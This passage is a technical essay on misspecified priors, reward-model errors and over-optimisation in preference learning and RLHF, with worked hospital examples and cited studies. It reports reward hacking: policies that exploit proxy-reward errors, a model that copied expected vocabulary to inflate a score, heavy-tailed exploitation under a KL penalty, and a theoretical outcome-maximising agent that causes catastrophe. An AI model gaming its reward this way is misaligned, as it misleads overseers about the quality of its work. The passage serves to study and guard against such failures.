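Active selection only works if the learner is uncertain where it is likely to be wrong. If a specialist's guess or an AI judge has made it confident in a wrong answer, it won't prioritise the comparisons that would correct the mistake. A wrong prior usually fades as labels accumulate from a fixed set, but it lasts much longer when the learner selects its own comparisons. It can do the most damage when a policy is heavily optimised against the resulting reward, because training then favours answers whose reward is too high.

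### A fixed set of labels

The break-even condition given earlier describes how a wrong guess about one reward gap fades. The same thing happens when the learner has to decide between separate hypotheses. Suppose 70% of doctors prefer the thorough version of an answer, but the hospital gives this possibility a weight of only 1% and puts the other 99% on an even split. A vote for the thorough answer multiplies the odds of the truth by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and a vote against it multiplies them by 0.6. On average, each label adds

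$$0.7 \log 1.4 + 0.3 \log 0.6 \approx 0.082$$

to the logarithm of the odds. Getting from 1:99 to even odds takes a gain of $\log 99$, or 4.6, which is about 56 labels. If the hospital had given the truth a weight of one in a million, it would take about 168. Extreme confidence is therefore fairly cheap to correct, as long as the weight isn't zero.

If the prior gives the true hypothesis zero weight, no number of labels can correct it. Suppose the true majority is 70%, but the hospital considers only an even split and a 95% majority. More votes will make it more certain of the even split, because that is the better predictor of the two. Strictly sparse models and frozen encoders fail in the same way.

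### Labels that the learner chooses

Suppose the hospital has a familiar template for discharge letters, which doctors accept 50% of the time, and a new one. The hospital considers two possible acceptance rates for the new template, 53.5% and 46.5%, and the true rate is 53.5%. Under Thompson sampling, if the hospital assigns probability $p$ to the true rate, it tries the new template with probability $p$. If $p$ is low, the hospital therefore rarely tries the new template and collects little data that could correct its prior.

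Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, worked out how much this costs in problems with two options and two hypotheses. Over $T$ rounds, the worst-case regret is of order

$$\sqrt{T/p} \;\;\text{for a poor prior}, \qquad \sqrt{(1-p)\,T} \;\;\text{for a good one}.$$

With $T = 10{,}000$, this gives about 1,000 at $p = 0.01$ and 10 at $p = 0.99$. Both figures leave out constants that matter a lot, so the formulas show how regret grows but don't predict its size. In the template example, a hospital that never used the new template would lose only about 350 acceptable letters, and Liu and Li prove lower bounds of only 4.2 and 0.7.

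The example also shows why correction is slow. Each trial of the new template adds about 0.01 to the log odds of the truth. Starting from $p = 0.01$, a hospital that tested the new template every time would reach even odds after about 460 trials. A hospital using Thompson sampling tests it only once in 100 rounds at first, and more often as $p$ rises. If we ignore chance fluctuations, that hospital reaches even odds after about 10,200 rounds.

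Chance can make this worse when early rejections push $p$, the weight on the truth, so far down that the learner almost stops testing. Liu and Li's proofs use the fact that the average of $1/p$ stays constant as data arrive. A few of these unlucky runs keep that average from falling, even though $p$ tends to rise. Such runs are rare, because the constant average also implies that $p$ has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its starting value. A learner that always picks the option it currently thinks best lacks this protection, because it never tries the new template and so never sees evidence against its belief.

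Preference fine-tuning can produce the same trap without any deliberate selection. Suppose one answer in ten contains a worked explanation, and a wrong prior makes the reward model underrate such answers by 0.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reweighting formula multiplies their odds by $e^{-5}$, so only about one answer in 1,300 will contain a worked explanation. The next 1,000 pairs will include only one or two such answers, so the doctors will have almost no chance to object. Choosing pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees doesn't help if all the models learned the mistake from the same AI judge, because their scores will then agree.

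### Short and long horizons

Personal assistants face a different version of the problem, since they meet many users and ask each one only a few questions. The prior is then an assumption about the whole population of users. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compare Thompson sampling with the right population prior $P$ and a wrong one $P'$. Over $H$ steps, the average loss from using the wrong one is at most

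$$2H^2 \times \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \times B$$

where $B$ is the range of the rewards. The total variation distance TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any event. The formula contains $H^2$ because a wrong prior can change the choice at any of the $H$ steps, and each changed choice can affect the data and rewards at all the later steps. Simchowitz and colleagues show that the bound is tight for the worst priors, apart from constants. For methods that draw $k$ samples from the posterior at each step, it is $k$ times as large.

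With a TV distance of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, the wrong prior costs at most 2 out of a possible 10 over 10 steps. Over 50 steps the bound equals the maximum total reward of 50, so the bound is uninformative for longer horizons. A learner that gives the truth some weight should still recover in the long run. By Liu and Li's formula at $p = 0.01$, the regret per round is of order 0.1 after 10,000 rounds and 0.01 after a million. For a specialist project with a few hundred labels, the short-horizon bound is no longer useful and the long-run recovery has hardly begun.

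A prior can also be wrong about how much there is to learn. A prediction of 50% doesn't show how much another label would reveal, as with the known tie and the disputed pairs described earlier. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) find that methods relying only on a prediction of the next outcome can keep losing at a constant rate. Their method generates whole sequences of future outcomes, and they prove that its regret is limited by the model's prediction loss on past data. A team can measure that loss before letting the model choose any questions.

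### Training hard on a wrong reward

Stiennon and colleagues' summaries got worse when the policy trained too hard on the reward model, and the harmlessness judge that rewarded empty answers is a more extreme case. To study such over-optimisation cheaply, researchers usually let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people and train a smaller proxy on its choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, established this approach. It found that the gold reward after reinforcement learning follows

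$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training set. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$, and the reward is back at its starting level at $d = e^{a/b}$. The KL divergence there is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak. If the best policy is 10 nats from the reference model (nats are the units of KL divergence with natural logarithms), the formula predicts that training beyond 74 nats is worse than no training.

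In those experiments, at a given divergence, a KL penalty raised the proxy reward but didn't measurably change the gold reward. The penalty therefore seems to have helped only by keeping the policy from moving too far.

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

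How far a team can safely train depends on how many labels it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a simple rule for this. If $M$ comparisons inform the reward and the policy may move $K$ nats from the reference model, the achievable gain grows like

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

The logarithm comes from the number of answers people have seen. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and if rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $2M$ answers is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log 2M}$ above average. This bound is 3.9 standard deviations for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000. Ten times as many labels support only $\log 10$, or 2.3, more nats of divergence.

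In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With the smallest proxy, the predicted curve explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable reward, compared with 80% for growth proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence supports slow growth more firmly than the exact formula. The trend also held when noise flipped a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers, which uses much less divergence than reinforcement learning. Their rule is therefore better for judging how much further a team can train after collecting more labels than for setting an absolute limit.

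Fresh labels help more than a stricter penalty. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) collected 1,000 simulated labels on the latest policy's answers in each of four training rounds. After one round, the gold reward turned negative once the policy was more than about 200 nats from the reference model. After four rounds it stayed positive, even when the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 labels, though training on all 4,000 worked best. The gains flattened after about three rounds, and a little over-optimisation always remained.

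Wolf and colleagues also found that over-optimised policies are hard to fix. A policy that continued from the previous round's weights did not recover, even though its reward model kept getting new labels. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable choice. At the doctors' rate used earlier, 4,000 labels would cost about $84,000.

A wrong reward doesn't always make a model worse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy which adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors coincide with the behaviour that training favours. The paper cites a case in which changes to a prompt raised a score for matching human reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt mostly led the model to copy the expected vocabulary, and the model was no better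 at finding defects.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines in theory how bad the outcome could get with much more capable systems. It considers an agent that knows its environment thoroughly and maximises a fixed reward based only on outcomes. Under its conditions, this agent does worse than a policy that knows nothing. A highly competent robot with an almost arbitrary goal rearranges the world to suit that goal, which is worse than an untrained robot falling over and lying there harmlessly.

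Marklund and colleagues argue that a designer would have to supply an impractically large number of bits of information to specify a safe reward. 10,000 labels at 0.36 bits each supply about 3,600 bits. The argument assumes a fixed reward, whereas Wolf and colleagues kept correcting theirs. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount also avoids the bad outcome and even produces good ones, much as moderate training on an imperfect reward model does.

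### When a KL penalty fails

The KL penalty is meant to discourage a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail if very large errors are not rare enough. They write the proxy reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value of an answer and $X$ is the error.

Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model, except that it assigns total probability $1/t$ to answers whose error is larger than $t$. These answers contribute at least $t \times 1/t = 1$ to the average proxy reward, however large $t$ is. The policy's KL divergence from the reference model depends on how often the reference model gives such answers. The table compares a heavy-tailed error, which exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, with a light-tailed one, which exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$.

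| Error threshold $t$ | Share of exploiting answers | KL cost, heavy tail | KL cost, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.14 nats | 0.67 nats |
| 100 | 1% | 0.036 nats | 0.94 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.006 nats | 0.99 nats |

With heavy-tailed errors, the policy can get extra reward with almost no penalty by very rarely giving a greatly overrated answer. Its other answers are no better than before, so the true value stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of the true value, weakening the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided the true value has no upper bound.

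The tested reward models looked light-tailed. A search also found token sequences that the Starling 7B reward model overrates, but a policy that used the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would move more than 13 nats from the reference model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Developers can rule out the extreme case by capping the score of each answer.

It is harder to ensure that a reward model's error is independent of true quality. If the model overrates long answers, its error depends on length, which also affects true quality, so the reassuring half of the theorem doesn't apply.

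### A wrong model of the person choosing

The Bradley-Terry model is itself a prior, because it gives no weight to patterns of choice that a single reward score can't represent. Suppose 70% of doctors prefer answer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. If each pair appears equally often, the best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split for every pair, an error that more labels don't correct.

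Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, take such misfits as given and try to limit the damage. They first train a more flexible model $p_\eta$ to predict choices, then fit the ordinary reward or policy with the loss

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}}(\theta; \text{people}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{labelled}}(\theta; p_\eta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fresh}}(\theta; p_\eta)$$

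The first term is the usual loss on the human labels. The second is the loss on the same pairs, with the flexible model's predictions in place of the labels. The third is the loss on new pairs drawn from the reference model, again using the flexible model's predictions. The three terms have the same structure as the correction for a biased judge's average.

The method helps because when a model can't fit everyone's choices, its fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs happen to be in the data. The extra terms remove much of that chance variation but not the misfit, so in the example with A, B and C, the method would only reach three equal rewards sooner. Ye and colleagues find no gain with large samples when the model is correctly specified, which agrees with the earlier argument that pure bias correction adds little to training.

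On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the method won 78% to 81% of comparisons with DPO and 53% to 64% with the strongest of nine alternatives. On AlpacaEval, it won 93.8% of comparisons with the model before preference training, while the strongest alternative won 90.9%. Correcting for length reduced that lead to less than one point. The gains on Reddit summaries were smaller, perhaps because the researchers had only an approximate reference model. GPT models judged all these results, so it isn't clear how much of a difference people would notice.

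A separate reward model may also handle such misfits better than DPO. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) simulated choices, 10% of which followed a rule other than Bradley-Terry. DPO reached an average reward of 0.82, compared with 0.87 to 0.89 for training with a large reward model. Guo's bound on the number of comparisons is less convincing, because it grows as the departures from Bradley-Terry shrink.

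Another option is to change how people choose. When raters compare clips of a car driving, they might add up the points collected in each clip or ask which clip shows better decisions, and these rules can give different answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to follow the rule built into the algorithm, and their choices then matched it closely. But in a follow-up with a new task, people did not conform to one of the two rules at all, possibly because of fatigue. Rewording the question was easier but worked only for some rules and settings. These experiments concern sequences of actions. When raters judge single answers from a language model, the rules mostly lead to the same choice.

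### Checking a judge with held-out labels

The most direct safeguard is to set aside some human comparisons that play no part in training. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI judge that is supposed to match doctors' choices 75% of the time, and wants to notice if it really matches only 60%. If the hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching the bad judge, it needs

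$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25} + 1.282\sqrt{0.60 \times 0.40}}{0.75 - 0.60}\right)^2 \approx 80$$

labels, or about $1,700 worth of doctors' time. It should raise the alarm if the judge matches 53 or fewer of the 80. The table applies the same formula to other cases, except for the second row, which uses a standard sequential test.

| What the hospital wants to notice | Labels needed |
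|---|---|
| The judge matches doctors 60% of the time, not 75% | 80 |
| The same, checking after each label and stopping early | 40 to 45 on average |
| The judge finds the truly better answer 60% of the time, not 75%, and doctors find it 84% of the time | 190 |
| The judge matches doctors 70% of the time, not 75% | 680 |
| A new version of the policy wins only 40% against the old one | 210 |
| A new version of the policy wins only 45% against the old one | 850 |

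Large errors can be detected with few labels, but detecting small ones can take as many labels as a modest training set. The third row needs more labels than the first because the doctors' mistakes make it harder to tell a good judge from a bad one.

The labels must also be new to the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that developers tuned until it matched 80% of human labels on a subset of 15 code directories. On the full set of 54 repositories, it matched 51.9%. New labels are also needed as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues found that the proxy and gold rewards diverged again as the policy moved away from the answers in the training data, so a check at the start of a round doesn't show that the proxy is still accurate at the end. Ten rounds with 80 new labels each would take 800 labels.

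### Testing, diluting and exploring

A team can also test whether the training labels conflict with the prior. For a single reward gap, it can compare the estimate from the data, $\hat\theta$, with the specialist's guess $\mu$:

$$z = \frac{\hat\theta - \mu}{\sqrt{v + 1/(nI)}}$$

If the prior is sound, $z$ should lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Checking this needs no extra labels, but it often misses moderate errors. For the earlier prior with variance 0.25 that was wrong by 1, the relative harm peaked at 32 comparisons, where the test would detect the error only about 29% of the time. If the specialist were wrong by 2, the test would detect the error about 89% of the time with just 16 comparisons.

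Since tests miss so much, it makes sense to dilute the prior in advance by mixing in a vague one. Suppose a specialist gives 99% to one of two hypotheses about a template, and the hospital uses 80% of that prior plus 20% of an even split. The weight on the truth becomes 89% if the specialist is right and 11% if not. Over 10,000 rounds, Liu and Li's formulas then give 33 instead of 10 if the specialist is right, and about 300 instead of 1,000 if not. By these figures, dilution helps on average if specialists who are 99% sure are wrong more than about 3% of the time, though the formulas' unknown constants could shift that threshold considerably. PBRR has a related safeguard, which is to rely less on the original proxy as labels accumulate, but this only works if the labels cover the proxy's mistakes.

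Forced exploration makes sure that they do. If the hospital uses the new template in 5% of rounds regardless of what it believes, the earlier rough calculation gives even odds after about 3,700 rounds instead of 10,200. If the specialist was right and the new template is worse, the 500 forced trials produce about 18 fewer acceptable letters.

A team could reserve 5% of its comparisons for kinds of answer that the current policy rarely gives. With 1,000 comparisons, that is 50 labels, or about $1,050. The reference model could supply these answers, or a specialist could if the reference model also rarely gives them.
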